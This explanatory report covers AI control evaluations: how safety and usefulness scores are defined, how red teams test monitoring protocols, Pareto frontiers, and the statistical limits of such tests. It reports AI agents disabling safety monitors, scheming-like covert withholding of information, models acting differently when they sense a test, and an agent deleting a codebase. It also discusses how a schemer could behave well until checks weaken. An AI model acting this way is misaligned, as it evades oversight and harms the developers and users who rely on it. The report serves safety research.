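# Safety–Usefulness Pareto Frontiers in AI Control Evaluations

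## What a control evaluation measures

A control evaluation tests whether a developer can safely use an AI model even if that model is working against the developer. Testers set fixed rules for checking the model's output. An adversary takes the model's place and tries to do serious damage under those rules, and the testers count how often it succeeds. The model also does ordinary work under the same rules, and the testers record how much of that work is useful. Each way of deploying the model therefore gets a safety score and a usefulness score. The two usually conflict, since a check that stops sabotage also delays, alters or discards some honest work.

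Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, originally motivated control evaluations with one threat, a model that secretly seeks power. According to Redwood Research's *Extending control evaluations to non-scheming…*, other kinds of model could also become adversarial, and many of them do not fit the usual description of a schemer. The scores are still defined in terms of the original threat.

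### Planning for scheming without knowing whether it occurs

An AI model is scheming if it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes several kinds of misaligned models and calls schemers the "scariest model class," though he grants that the others can be dangerous too. For example, a model that wants only the reward available in its current stretch of training might still try to seize control of the process that gives the reward.

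A schemer is especially hard to test because it has a reason to behave well whenever someone might be looking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer puts the chance of scheming at 10%, that an honest model would pass a behaviour test 99% of the time, and that a schemer would pass it 95% of the time. After a pass, Bayes' rule puts the chance of scheming at 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.891), or about 9.6%, so the developer has learned almost nothing. This problem already arises with recent models. Transformer, an online publication about AI, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra expressed far more awareness of being tested than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, considered its own tests less useful as a result.

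The direct evidence also does not settle whether any deployed model schemes. OpenAI and Apollo Research ran dozens of test scenarios and saw scheming-like behaviour in several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, as summarised in Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*. They measured covert action, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. This is a proxy for scheming, because a model can hide a fact in one staged scenario without holding any lasting hidden goal. In October 2026 OpenAI still had no satisfying explanation for two cases in which its agents had interfered with monitoring, and was testing whether its models tend to avoid being watched, as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety monitors*. In *Benevolent Schemers and Where to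 Find Them*, the forum writer N8 Programs (2026) reads several other recent cases as "sparks of scheming", with some of the reasoning a schemer would need but too little coherence to count as actual scheming. This is one commentator's reading, but it fairly reflects how unsettled the question is.

Developers deciding whether to deploy a model face a dilemma: precautions against a new risk may turn out to be useless, but waiting for clear evidence can mean neglecting the risk until it is too late. The International AI Safety Report described this dilemma, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) takes it up. Waiting is especially risky with scheming, because a competent schemer would try to withhold clear evidence. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* concludes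 that developers should rule out harm from scheming before they deploy a model. This may be possible even when ruling out scheming itself is not.

### Making a model trustworthy and limiting the harm it can do

A bank can vet its clerks for honesty, and it can also require a second signature on every large transfer in case the vetting fails. The bank can test the signature requirement without knowing which clerks are honest by asking someone to attempt a fraud. The requirement also slows down honest clerks, who have to wait for the second signature too.

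In AI safety, the counterpart of vetting is alignment, which Casper and colleagues define as creating or modifying an AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. They define control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, which is broad enough to include ordinary filters on a chatbot's answers. A control evaluation in Redwood's sense also requires the monitoring and intervention to work when the model is trying to defeat them.

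Developers use both approaches. In its safety documents for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls alignment its "primary lever" and also announces broad monitoring for misaligned behaviour. As evidence of better alignment, it reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is encouraging if Astra was behaving naturally, but Astra could also have become better at avoiding flags. OpenAI lists awareness of testing among the limits of its alignment results. A control evaluation avoids this problem by assuming from the start that the model is misaligned and trying to avoid detection.

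Control is therefore one way to build a safety case, which *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes as a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophe through scheming. Another way is to show that the model lacks the ability to scheme. The DeepMind tests check whether a model can work out its own situation and act on it, and whether it can reason about how to get around oversight. Scheming would require both skills, so a model that fails the tests very likely could not scheme successfully in deployment. This argument is strong and takes little work to make, but it no longer applies once a model passes the tests. Control does not depend on the model lacking these skills, although a more capable model will put more strain on the checks.

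The Singapore Consensus is the nearest thing to a collective statement of how much priority researchers give to control. It was published in July 2026 after a meeting that May, and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Casper and colleagues make control one of four broad research areas, alongside risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, and society's resilience to failures. They also single out three priorities as critical after the past year's events. Two concern misuse and open-weight models. The third groups evaluations with "alignment/control methods" for AI that resists oversight, so it does not separate control from alignment. Casper and colleagues do not rank the four areas, and they acknowledge in the conclusion that contributors disagree about how to prioritise the research, so the document does not support ranking control above or below alignment.

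Some of its detail still bears closely on control evaluations. The contributors list, as an open research problem, how to monitor smarter, untrusted systems using humans together with weaker, relatively trusted systems. They judge current AI capabilities insufficient for a loss of control, and describe assessing that risk as more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. They also warn that better oversight of very capable systems is not uniquely valuable for safety, because developers can use it to build systems beyond what humans can reliably monitor.

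### The parts of the test

The *untrusted model* is the capable model that might be scheming, though it may be honest. The *trusted model* is a weaker one that the developer judges unlikely to scheme, often because it seems to lack the skills. Developers need both because more capable models tend to be less trusted, and most of the usefulness lost to control comes from this.

A *protocol* is the set of rules by which people or machines check, replace or accept the untrusted model's work. Protocols commonly use three building blocks. In trusted monitoring, a trusted model rates how suspicious the untrusted model's work is. In deferral, a weaker model does the task instead when the untrusted model's work is flagged. In resampling, the untrusted model tries the same task again when its output is flagged. This report describes the results of control experiments only in general terms, without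 explaining how particular attacks or defences work.

The *red team* consists of the people or models that play the scheming model and try to cause a catastrophe despite the protocol. What counts as a catastrophe depends on the setting, and the testers have to define it beforehand. An *honest task* is one on which the model simply tries to do what it was asked.

### Safety and usefulness

In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Shlegeris defines two scores, safety and usefulness, as the expected utility of a deployment given that the model is scheming and given that it is not, respectively. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes to the person deciding, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

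Nobody can easily measure the whole expected utility of running a scheming model, so control researchers simplify. They assume that if the model is scheming, the risk of catastrophe swamps everything else about the deployment. Shlegeris accordingly writes safety as the probability of catastrophe given scheming. Taken literally, that number goes up as things get worse. The safety score S used from here on is its complement, so that higher is better:

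S = 1 − P(catastrophe | the model is scheming)

U = expected value of the work done, given that the model is not scheming

The vertical bar means "given that". Ranking protocols by the safety score S alone works when the possible harm is much larger than the value of the work, but it leaves out too much when the worst outcome is minor, such as a wasted afternoon. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, and let w be the value of the work a scheming model does if no catastrophe happens. The full expected utility under scheming is then S × w − (1 − S) × L. In an invented example, protocol A has S = 0.90 and w = 10, and protocol B has S = 0.95 and w = 2. If L is 10,000, A's expected utility is −991 and B's is about −498, so B is better, which matches the ranking by S. If L is only 20, A's expected utility is 7 and B's is 0.9, so ranking by S picks the wrong protocol.

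The split also determines how accidents are counted. Casper and colleagues mention an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. If such an agent had no hidden aim and simply made a mistake, the loss counts against U. A deployment can therefore have a high safety score and still have serious accidents.

Shlegeris offers two other pairs of definitions for other purposes. One pair compares the risk of acting with the risk of not acting. It defines safety as the probability that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe through misaligned actions, and usefulness as the probability that other people cause no catastrophe. This suits a developer who believes that a less careful rival is a year behind and that letting the rival catch up would be disastrous. Under these definitions, caution can raise the risk of catastrophe just as recklessness can, because an AI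 that spends its time waiting for human checks does less to prevent dangers from elsewhere.

The other pair keeps a measure of safety but expresses usefulness as *effective serial speed*, which is how fast the developer moves towards its goals compared with how fast it would move if it ignored the risk from its own AI. Shlegeris's example is a safeguard that slows the developer as much as a 20% slowdown of all its resources, both computing power and labour, so that a twelve-month project takes fifteen months. Managers will find this version the easiest to grasp, but it measures speed rather than outcomes. To weigh speed against safety, as Shlegeris notes, the developer needs a model of how a change in speed changes the risk.

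For a test, the pair that conditions on scheming has a practical advantage. The probability that one's own AI causes no catastrophe depends on how likely the AI is to be scheming in the first place, and nobody has a good estimate of that. S and U do not depend on it. Each takes one answer to the question as given and measures what follows. The estimate comes in only when someone has to choose a deployment. If p is the probability of scheming, the overall expected utility is

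p × (utility if scheming) + (1 − p) × (utility if not scheming)

and the evaluation supplies evidence about the two utilities while leaving p open. One person may put p at 1% and another at 30%, and they can still agree on every score. They will disagree about what the scores imply. With S = 0.95, an invented figure, the chance of a catastrophe from scheming is 0.05% for the one and 1.5% for the other. How developers in fact choose is a separate matter, on which Shlegeris has his own account.

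### Why the scores come from separate runs

The safety score S assumes the model will attack, while the usefulness score U assumes it is honest, so the two scores require separate runs. For S, a red team attacks in the model's place, since the model might never misbehave on its own, either because it is honest or because it has noticed the test. For U, the model works on honest tasks. If attacks were mixed in, the score would partly reflect the red team's priorities instead of measuring only the value of an honest model's work.

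Only the model's intentions may differ between the two runs. The protocol must be the same in both, because in real use nobody will know which case they are in. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that strict reviewers give S = 0.97 and U = 0.60, and relaxed reviewers give S = 0.80 and U = 0.88. If the reviewers are strict during the attack and relaxed during the honest work, the testers will record S = 0.97 and U = 0.88, a combination that no actual deployment would achieve. This mistake is easy to make unintentionally, for instance when reviewers know they are in a red-team exercise and pay closer attention than usual.

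### Two reference points

A protocol's scores mean little without a comparison. A usefulness score of 0.82 could be excellent or could mean that a good model is being wasted, depending on what the developer could have achieved without the protocol. Evaluations therefore compare the protocol with two simple deployments.

At one extreme, the untrusted model runs with no checks. An honest model does its best work when nobody delays it or replaces its output, so usefulness (U) is normally at its highest. Safety (S) is normally at its lowest, but it can be above zero, because a scheming model may still fail for lack of skill or opportunity.

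The other is the trusted model used alone. The untrusted model does none of the work and so cannot cause a catastrophe, which is why testers put S at or near 1. U drops to the level the weaker model can achieve. That value of S is a judgement, however, because no red team has attacked the trusted model to measure it. Casper and colleagues point out that when some AI systems oversee others, the alignment of the overseers is unverified. If the trusted model is scheming, its actual safety is lower than the assigned S, and every protocol that relies on that model has the same problem.

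In this invented example, usefulness (U) is the share of tasks done correctly, and safety (S) is the share of red-team attempts that fail. Without a protocol, the untrusted model completes 180 of 200 honest tasks and the red team succeeds in 70 of 100 attempts, so U = 0.90 and S = 0.30. The trusted model completes 110 of the same 200 tasks, so U = 0.55, and S is assumed to be 1. A protocol with U = 0.82 and S = 0.92 keeps 0.27 of the untrusted model's 0.35 advantage in usefulness, or about 77%. If the untrusted model is scheming, the protocol cuts the chance of catastrophe from 70% to 8%.

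The reference points can also show that a developer has little need for a protocol. If the trusted model had completed 176 of the tasks, it would have had U = 0.88, and the developer could use it alone and give up two points of usefulness. If the red team had failed in every attempt against free use, the developer would have reason to ask whether the model was harmless or the red team was weak.

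## How two scores become a frontier

Testers usually compare several protocols, or one protocol at several settings, and give each option a safety score S and a usefulness score U. The safest option is rarely the most useful, so the two scores do not put the options in a single order. But if one option is both safer and more useful than another, nobody has a reason to use the worse one, however likely they think scheming is.

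### Dominance

The formal version of this idea comes from the mathematics of pursuing several goals at once. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, state it for any number of risks, where lower is better. For two scores where higher is better, option X *dominates* option Y if

S(X) ≥ S(Y) and U(X) ≥ U(Y), with at least one of the two inequalities strict.

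The *Pareto frontier*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of options that no other option dominates. A developer can ignore the dominated options without losing anything.

To find the frontier, testers sort the options from safest to least safe, putting the more useful one first where two are equally safe. They keep the first option, then go down the list and keep each option that is more useful than every one kept so far. They discard the rest, because for each of those an earlier option is at least as safe and at least as useful. Two options with identical scores do not dominate each other, but the procedure keeps only one of them, which leaves the curve unchanged.

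This invented example has five options. A is the untrusted model with no checks, E is the trusted model alone, and B, C and D are protocols. Usefulness is a share of what A achieves, so A scores 1.00.

| Option | Safety (S) | Usefulness (U) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.00 | 0.60 | kept |
| D | 0.93 | 0.80 | kept |
| B | 0.80 | 0.95 | kept |
| C | 0.78 | 0.90 | discarded |
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | kept |

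Usefulness rises from E to D to B and then drops at C. B is both safer and more useful than C, so B dominates C. A is the least safe of the five, but it stays on the frontier because none of the others is as useful.

The frontier shows how much usefulness is lost per unit of safety gained. Moving from A to B loses 0.05 of usefulness and gains 0.20 of safety, a ratio of 0.25. The ratio rises to 0.15 / 0.13, or about 1.15, from B to D, and to 0.20 / 0.07, or about 2.86, from D to E. Comparing only the two reference points, A and E, gives a ratio of 1.00, which hides the much lower ratio of 0.25 for the first half of the safety gain.

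These trade-off rates depend on which options the testers tried. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a search usually isn't guaranteed to find the best options, so its frontier only approximates the true one. Adding a sixth protocol at (0.95, 0.85) would remove D from the frontier and change the trade-off rates on either side.

### Choosing between two options by lot

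A developer can also choose between two options at random, drawing once for the whole deployment and using X with probability q and Y otherwise. An honest model does not respond to the draw, so the expected usefulness is the weighted average of U(X) and U(Y). *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof of this for error and cost, and the same reasoning holds for any two expected scores when there is no adversary.

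Safety needs more care because the red team chooses its attack to suit the protocol. Write s(X, a) for the probability that option X withstands attack a. The red team looks for the attack that works best, so S(X) is the smallest value of s(X, a) over all attacks. If the red team has to choose its attack without seeing the draw, then

S(mix) = min over a of [q × s(X, a) + (1 − q) × s(Y, a)]

≥ q × [min over a of s(X, a)] + (1 − q) × [min over a of s(Y, a)] = q × S(X) + (1 − q) × S(Y).

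The inequality holds because the red team must use the same attack against both options on the first line, but can choose the best attack against each on the second. The worst case of the mixture is therefore at least as good as the weighted average of the two worst cases.

A random mixture of two options can be safer than either one alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the red team has two attacks. One succeeds 20% of the time against X and never against Y, and the other does the reverse, so both options have S = 0.80. If X and Y are each chosen at random half the time, either attack succeeds only 10% of the time, and the mixture has S = 0.90.

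Economists have the same result for voting rules. Mennle and Seuken (2015), in *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms*, score a rule by how much a voter can gain from lying and by how far the outcome falls short of some goal, such as picking the most popular candidate. They prove that a mixture of two rules does at least as well on both measures as the weighted average of the two rules' scores, and they give an example where the mixture beats both rules on both measures. The organiser chooses between the rules at random after voters have submitted their preferences, so no voter can tailor a lie to the chosen rule.

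Keeping the draw secret matters just as much in a control evaluation. If the red team sees a single draw before it attacks, it can choose the best attack for whichever option came up, and the mixture's safety falls back to the weighted average. If the developer draws again for every task and the model can see each draw, safety can fall below that average, because a scheming model could behave well until the weaker option comes up. The mixture might then be no safer than the weaker option.

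In the five-option example, choosing between B and E with equal probability gives an average safety of (0.80 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.90 and an average usefulness of (0.95 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.775. The mixture's safety S is exactly 0.90, even though the inequality allows a mixture to be safer than the average. E is assumed to withstand every attack, so the best attack on B is also the best attack on the mixture. D, at (0.93, 0.80), therefore dominates the mixture.

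In other cases, choosing at random between two options beats a third. No single option dominates an option F at (0.95, 0.70), for example, because D is less safe and E is less useful. But a developer who uses D with probability 5/7 and E with probability 2/7 gets a safety of at least 0.95 and a usefulness of about 0.74, which beats F. Some evaluators therefore draw the frontier with straight lines between the options and drop any option below them. The resulting outline is the *convex hull*. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) draws it for the cost and accuracy of AI agents on 164 programming problems, on the grounds that a user can always choose between two agents at random.

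When protocols can be mixed at random, the frontier has a predictable shape. Mennle and Seuken show that in their setting the first bit of manipulability a designer accepts improves outcomes the most, and each further bit improves them by the same amount or less. Similarly, a developer who starts from the trusted model alone gets the best rate on the curve by moving from E to D, which gains 0.20 of usefulness and gives up 0.07 of safety. This pattern follows from mixing alone. If moving to a protocol gained less usefulness per unit of safety than moving on to the next one, a random mix of its neighbours would beat it. The safety lost per unit of usefulness therefore never falls along a convex hull, whatever the protocols are.

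Choosing at random between two protocols is more useful as a standard of comparison than as a way to decide how carefully to guard a dangerous model. Few developers would want to decide that by chance, since the draw leaves them with one protocol or the other. In the example, a random choice between A and E that reaches an average safety of 0.80 has an average usefulness of 0.80, while B has a usefulness of 0.95 at the same safety. Even C, which B dominates, does better than a random choice between A and E. A protocol that did worse would be hard to justify, because the random choice would be simpler to run.

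### Options between full trust and none

Whether any option can beat such a lot depends on the task. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies this question in theory. In its model, a designer decides which patients to treat and can ask for advice from an AI that may or may not be aligned. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and treating nobody is worth 0. The designer knows from past records what share of patients need treatment and would notice advice that contradicted the records. The designer's only control over the AI is how much information about the patients to give it. More information helps an aligned AI pick out the right patients but also helps a misaligned AI mislead the designer. Each choice leads to a worst-case payoff and a best-case payoff, which correspond to S and U respectively.

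Suppose 40% of patients need treatment. If the designer tells the AI nothing, the best plan is to treat nobody, and the payoff is 0 in both the best and worst cases. At the other extreme, the designer gives the AI an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group is exactly the patients who need treatment, and the payoff is 0.4. In the worst case, the smaller group is again exactly those patients, but a misaligned AI reports that nobody in it needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. The report fits the records because two thirds of 60% is 40%. The designer treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and the payoff is −0.6.

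The designer can also choose an attribute that singles out slightly less than 20% of the patients. To get the larger group treated, the AI would have to claim that at least half of it needs treatment, which would be more than 40% of all patients and would contradict the records. The AI can therefore affect only the small group, so the best case is about 0.2 and the worst about −0.2. This intermediate option is clearly better than a lottery that gives the AI full information one time in three, which has the same worst case but a best case of only about 0.13.

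The advantage disappears when fewer than a third or more than two thirds of the patients need treatment. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the frontier is then a straight line from no trust to full trust, so the designer could reach every point on it by choosing randomly between the two. Their model is narrow, since the AI can only report statistics and the worst case assumes both a hostile AI and unfavorable facts. Still, it shows that useful middle options are not guaranteed. Published control experiments have found options that lie between the two reference points on both scores.

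### The knee, the area and curves that cross

People often want to reduce a curve to one point or one number. One candidate is the *knee*, where the curve turns from fairly flat to steep. Extra safety reduces usefulness only a little before the knee and much more after it. On a chart of the five-option example with equal scales, the line turns by about 35 degrees at B and 22 degrees at D, so the knee is at B.

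The knee's location depends on how the chart is scaled. Shrinking the usefulness axis to a third of its height makes the line turn by 16 degrees at B and 23 degrees at D, which moves the knee to D although no score has changed. Using equal scales is no more correct, because a unit of safety and a unit of usefulness measure different things. The rates at which safety trades off against usefulness are the same on every chart, so it is better to report those and let readers decide which trade-offs they would accept.

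The other common summary is the area under the frontier. *Faster Computation of Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2014) defines it by means of a reference point that is worse than every option. Each option gets a rectangle with the reference point at its lower left corner and the option at its upper right corner, and the result is the area that all the rectangles cover together. With more than two scores it is a volume, which is why the usual name is *hypervolume*. With the reference point at (0, 0), the five-option example has an area of

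0.60 × 1.00 + 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.13 × 0.80 + 0.07 × 0.60 = 0.936.

C adds nothing to the area, because its rectangle lies inside B's. In general, a new option increases the area only if no existing option matches or beats it on both scores.

Area becomes less reliable when two curves cross. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two teams share the reference points A and E. One team has built protocol B, at (0.80, 0.95), and the other a stricter protocol G, at (0.95, 0.75). If both teams allow lots, their curves cross at a safety of about 0.89. The team with B offers more usefulness below that level, and the team with G offers more above it. Measured from (0, 0), the team with B has the larger area, 0.910 against 0.893. But for a developer who would never accept a safety below 0.80, only the area above that level matters, and there the team with G has the larger area, 0.143 against 0.120.

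Published comparisons have the same weakness. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives an example in which one set of solutions beats another by 44 to 40, then loses by 48 to 49 after the reference point moves slightly. Researchers often put the reference point slightly beyond the worst value of each score on the frontier. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns that this fails when methods differ widely in quality, because the weak ones can fall outside the region and all score zero. Switching to another summary does not solve the problem. *Quality Indicators for Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point* (2023) reports that the ranking of search methods depends on which summary the researcher picks.

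One frontier can cover clearly more area than another and still cross it. Feurer and colleagues tuned two kinds of classifier on a set of credit data, scoring each setting for precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives it finds). After 200 settings, the first classifier's frontier covered more area than the second's on fresh data, even when they judged the first pessimistically and the second optimistically. But the second still had settings that nothing on the first's frontier dominated, so they declined to call either classifier generally better.

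If one curve lies above another everywhere, every developer can agree that it is better. If the curves cross, which is better depends on how much usefulness a developer will give up for safety, and comparing them by area builds in that choice through the position of the reference point. A developer with access to both protocols doesn't need to rank the teams, because B and G are both on the combined frontier and the developer can choose between them.

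### Noise and lucky settings

Each score is an estimate from a limited number of runs, although we have treated the scores as exact so far. If a protocol survives 93 of 100 independent red-team attempts, the measured S is 0.93, with a standard error of √(0.93 × 0.07 / 100), or about 2.6 percentage points. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, so a true value of 0.90 or 0.96 would be unsurprising. The standard error does not account for failures too rare to appear in 100 runs.

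Errors of that size can rearrange a frontier. D's lead over the even lot between B and E was 3 points of safety. If the scores for B and D each came from 100 runs, the standard error of that lead would be about 3.2 points, so the testers could not be confident that D was safer. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (2023) distinguishes three errors that noise can cause: pushing a good option off the frontier, putting a bad one on it, or leading the person deciding to choose the wrong option from it. All three could happen in the five-option example. C is truly worse than B, but by only 2 points of safety. If the testers ran 100 attempts against each, C would score as safer than B about a third of the time and would then appear on the frontier, even if the testers knew the usefulness scores exactly.

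These errors are as likely to help an option as to hurt it, and more runs would reduce them. Building the frontier from the options that scored best adds an error that always favours the chosen options, because an option can score well by luck. Suppose a team tries 20 settings of a protocol, each with a true safety of 0.90, and runs 100 attempts against each. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 0.95. If the team reports that score, it claims to have halved the risk, even though all the settings are equally safe. Farzaneh and Simeone describe the same problem in ordinary tuning, where picking the lowest measured error can favour settings that only look good on that particular sample.

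Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how much damage this does in machine learning. They reanalysed tuning runs from seven large studies, leaving out runs in which tuning had barely helped. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the final setting did at least as well on fresh data as every setting that had held the lead earlier. In about 10%, it did worse on fresh data than the default or the first setting tried. The figures varied a lot between studies, and one showed almost no effect. Schneider and colleagues were particularly concerned about small data sets. Control evaluations may well have this problem, because a red-team attempt usually takes far more resources than scoring one more row of a table.

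The same distortion can affect every point on a frontier. Feurer and colleagues tracked it as they tried more settings. For one classifier, the area under the frontier on the tuning data rose from 0.566 after 50 settings to 0.656 after 500. They then scored the chosen settings on fresh data and drew two frontiers, an optimistic one for a user who picks the settings that hold up and a pessimistic one for a user who picks those that turn out worst. The optimistic area rose to 0.638. The pessimistic area reached 0.606 after 200 settings and then fell to 0.572. For the other classifier, both areas on fresh data were smaller after 500 settings than after 50, although the area on the tuning data had grown from 0.580 to 0.634. This was an initial study on a single data set, so the effects may differ in size elsewhere, but their direction is what one would expect from selection.

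The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of runs and score them on another. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a strict version called *Pareto testing*. In a control evaluation, it would work roughly like this. The testers use the first batch of runs to find the apparent frontier, and rank the options on it by how likely they are to meet a fixed target, such as S of at least 0.90. They then test the options in that order on the second batch. An option passes if the new runs give strong enough evidence that it meets the target, and the testers stop at the first failure. Because they fixed the order before the second batch, the chance of approving any option that misses the target stays below a limit set in advance, such as 10%.

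Guaranteeing that one score meets its target does not ensure that the other will. In a simulated wireless network with limits on two delays, a procedure that guaranteed only one limit, whichever it was, exceeded the other in more than 80% of repetitions. Pareto testing kept both delays within their limits. Control testers who need minimum levels of both safety and usefulness would have to include both in the test.

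Splitting 100 runs into two batches of 50 to get this guarantee raises the standard error of a score of 0.93 from 2.6 to 3.6 points, so fewer good options will pass. The proof assumes that both batches are independent samples from the same source. A red team that improves between batches breaks that assumption, although a protocol that still passes against the stronger red team has met a harder test. For the safety score, the second batch must consist of new attempts, because replaying the old ones would repeat any luck that affected the first score.

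*Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) recommends scoring each frontier again on a separate test set, and describes the new frontier and its area as unbiased. Feurer and colleagues warn that some of the chosen settings will turn out to be dominated on the new data. A team that drops those settings and draws a new curve through the rest will overstate its results, because a developer relying on the first batch of data could have deployed one of the dropped settings. A fair report gives the new scores of every setting chosen on the first batch, including those no longer on the frontier.

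## The safety score and how much a test can establish

Testing a protocol again on fresh runs corrects for luck, but it cannot expose a weakness that the red team never tried to exploit. How much a developer can trust a safety score therefore depends on the attacks the red team tried as well as the number of runs.

### A minimum over strategies

A protocol's true safety S is, as before, the smallest value of s(a), its chance of withstanding strategy a, taken over the set A of all strategies open to the model. No red team can try everything in A. If it tries only a smaller set T, the testers measure the minimum over T. Adding a strategy to T either leaves the minimum where it was or lowers it, so

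min over a in A of s(a) ≤ min over a in T of s(a).

Apart from sampling error, the measured score is an upper limit on the true score. In a hypothetical example, a protocol withstands three strategies with probabilities 0.97, 0.94 and 0.90, so S is the lowest of the three, 0.90. A fourth strategy with s = 0.98 leaves S unchanged. A fifth with s = 0.72 lowers S to 0.72, and testing more strategies cannot raise it.

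Readers cannot tell from the score alone how far it overstates a protocol's safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, because teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs. Results also vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. If two red teams score the same protocol at 0.95 and 0.80, averaging the scores would be a mistake, because the second team probably found something the first one missed. Uneven effort can also distort a frontier, since a protocol that faced a weaker red team may look safer than its neighbours for that reason alone.

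Picking the best-scoring setting of a protocol tends to overstate its safety, but sampling error can also make the score too low when the red team picks the most successful of several attacks. Suppose ten strategies each succeed 10% of the time (an invented figure) and the red team runs each one 100 times. The strategy with the most successes will have about 15 on average, which gives a measured S of about 0.85 instead of 0.90. Fresh runs of that strategy correct this error too.

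Mistakes in scoring matter too. In Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the judge is whoever or whatever decides if an attack succeeded. If the judge recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes, a true success rate α will on average appear as

t × α + f × (1 − α).

In one of their examples, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the recorded rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. When successes are rare, f matters most. With invented values of α = 2%, t = 0.9 and f = 0.03, the recorded rate is 4.7%, more than twice the true one. Missing real successes is more dangerous than recording false ones, because it makes the protocol look safer than it is.

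### Worst case and average case

Many safety tests report an average over tasks or attacks instead of a minimum. Suppose a red team has three strategies, two that each succeed 2% of the time and one that succeeds 30% of the time. The average safety is about 0.89, and the worst-case safety is 0.70.

A control evaluation assumes an opponent that picks its strategy, so S has to be a minimum, which measures how often the protocol would hold against that opponent. An average measures how often things will go wrong in use that resembles the test. It suits ordinary mistakes, because nobody aims those at the protocol's weakest point.

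An average is also easy to inflate. If the red team adds seven more strategies that succeed 2% of the time, the average safety rises to about 0.95 while the minimum stays at 0.70, although the protocol is as weak as before.

### One attempt or a whole deployment

A safety score also needs a unit, such as a single attempt or a whole deployment. If a protocol stops each of 100 independent attempts with probability 0.99, it stops all of them with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Only the second number is the probability of getting through the deployment without a catastrophe. The table shows how quickly the gap between the two widens as the number of attempts grows.

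| Chance of stopping one attempt | All of 100 attempts | All of 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Changing the unit can make two results incomparable without anyone noticing. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison that scored one method on a single response and the other on the best of 392. If each response has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 succeeds, so the second method would have looked far stronger even if it had added nothing.

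The number of attempts a scheming model gets depends partly on what happens when one fails. If the developer recognises every stopped attempt and withdraws the model after the first, a protocol that stops 99% of attempts has S = 0.99 for the whole deployment. Suppose instead that 1% of attempts succeed, 19% lead to withdrawal and 80% fail unnoticed (these numbers are invented). The model can try again after each unnoticed failure, so its chance of eventually succeeding is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%.

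The figure of 0.37 also assumes that the attempts are independent. If one hidden weakness decides the outcome of all 100 attempts, either all succeed or all fail, and the chance of stopping them all is still 0.99. Testers who don't know how attempts depend on one another can use the *union bound*, under which the chance of at least one success is at most the sum of the individual chances. For 100 attempts at 1% each, that sum is 100%, so the bound rules nothing out. At 0.01% each, the total risk is at most 1%.

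Tasks also differ in how likely they are to go wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the chance of at least one bad output from n queries as

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the chance that query i produces one. They used the riskiest queries in a small test to predict how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set. When they predicted from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is useful for ordinary deployments, which are usually far larger than any test. But the method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source and that the model treats them alike. A scheming model could behave well throughout the small test.

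If a catastrophe takes several steps, the result also depends on how much progress the model loses when a step fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) reanalyses a test in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models attempted a four-step task. Each model had ten runs at each step, starting from a prepared position, and failed every time. If a failure sends the model back to the beginning, each model's forty failed runs establish with 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. A computer-assisted proof extends that to 185 attempts. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, the same runs establish the 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

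The gap is large because a model that loses its progress after each failure needs four successes in a row, while a model that keeps its progress needs only four in total. If each step succeeds with a small probability p, the first model's chance of finishing within B attempts is about B × p⁴, and the second's is about (B × p)⁴ / 24. With invented values of B = 100 and p = 0.001, the second chance is about 40,000 times the first.

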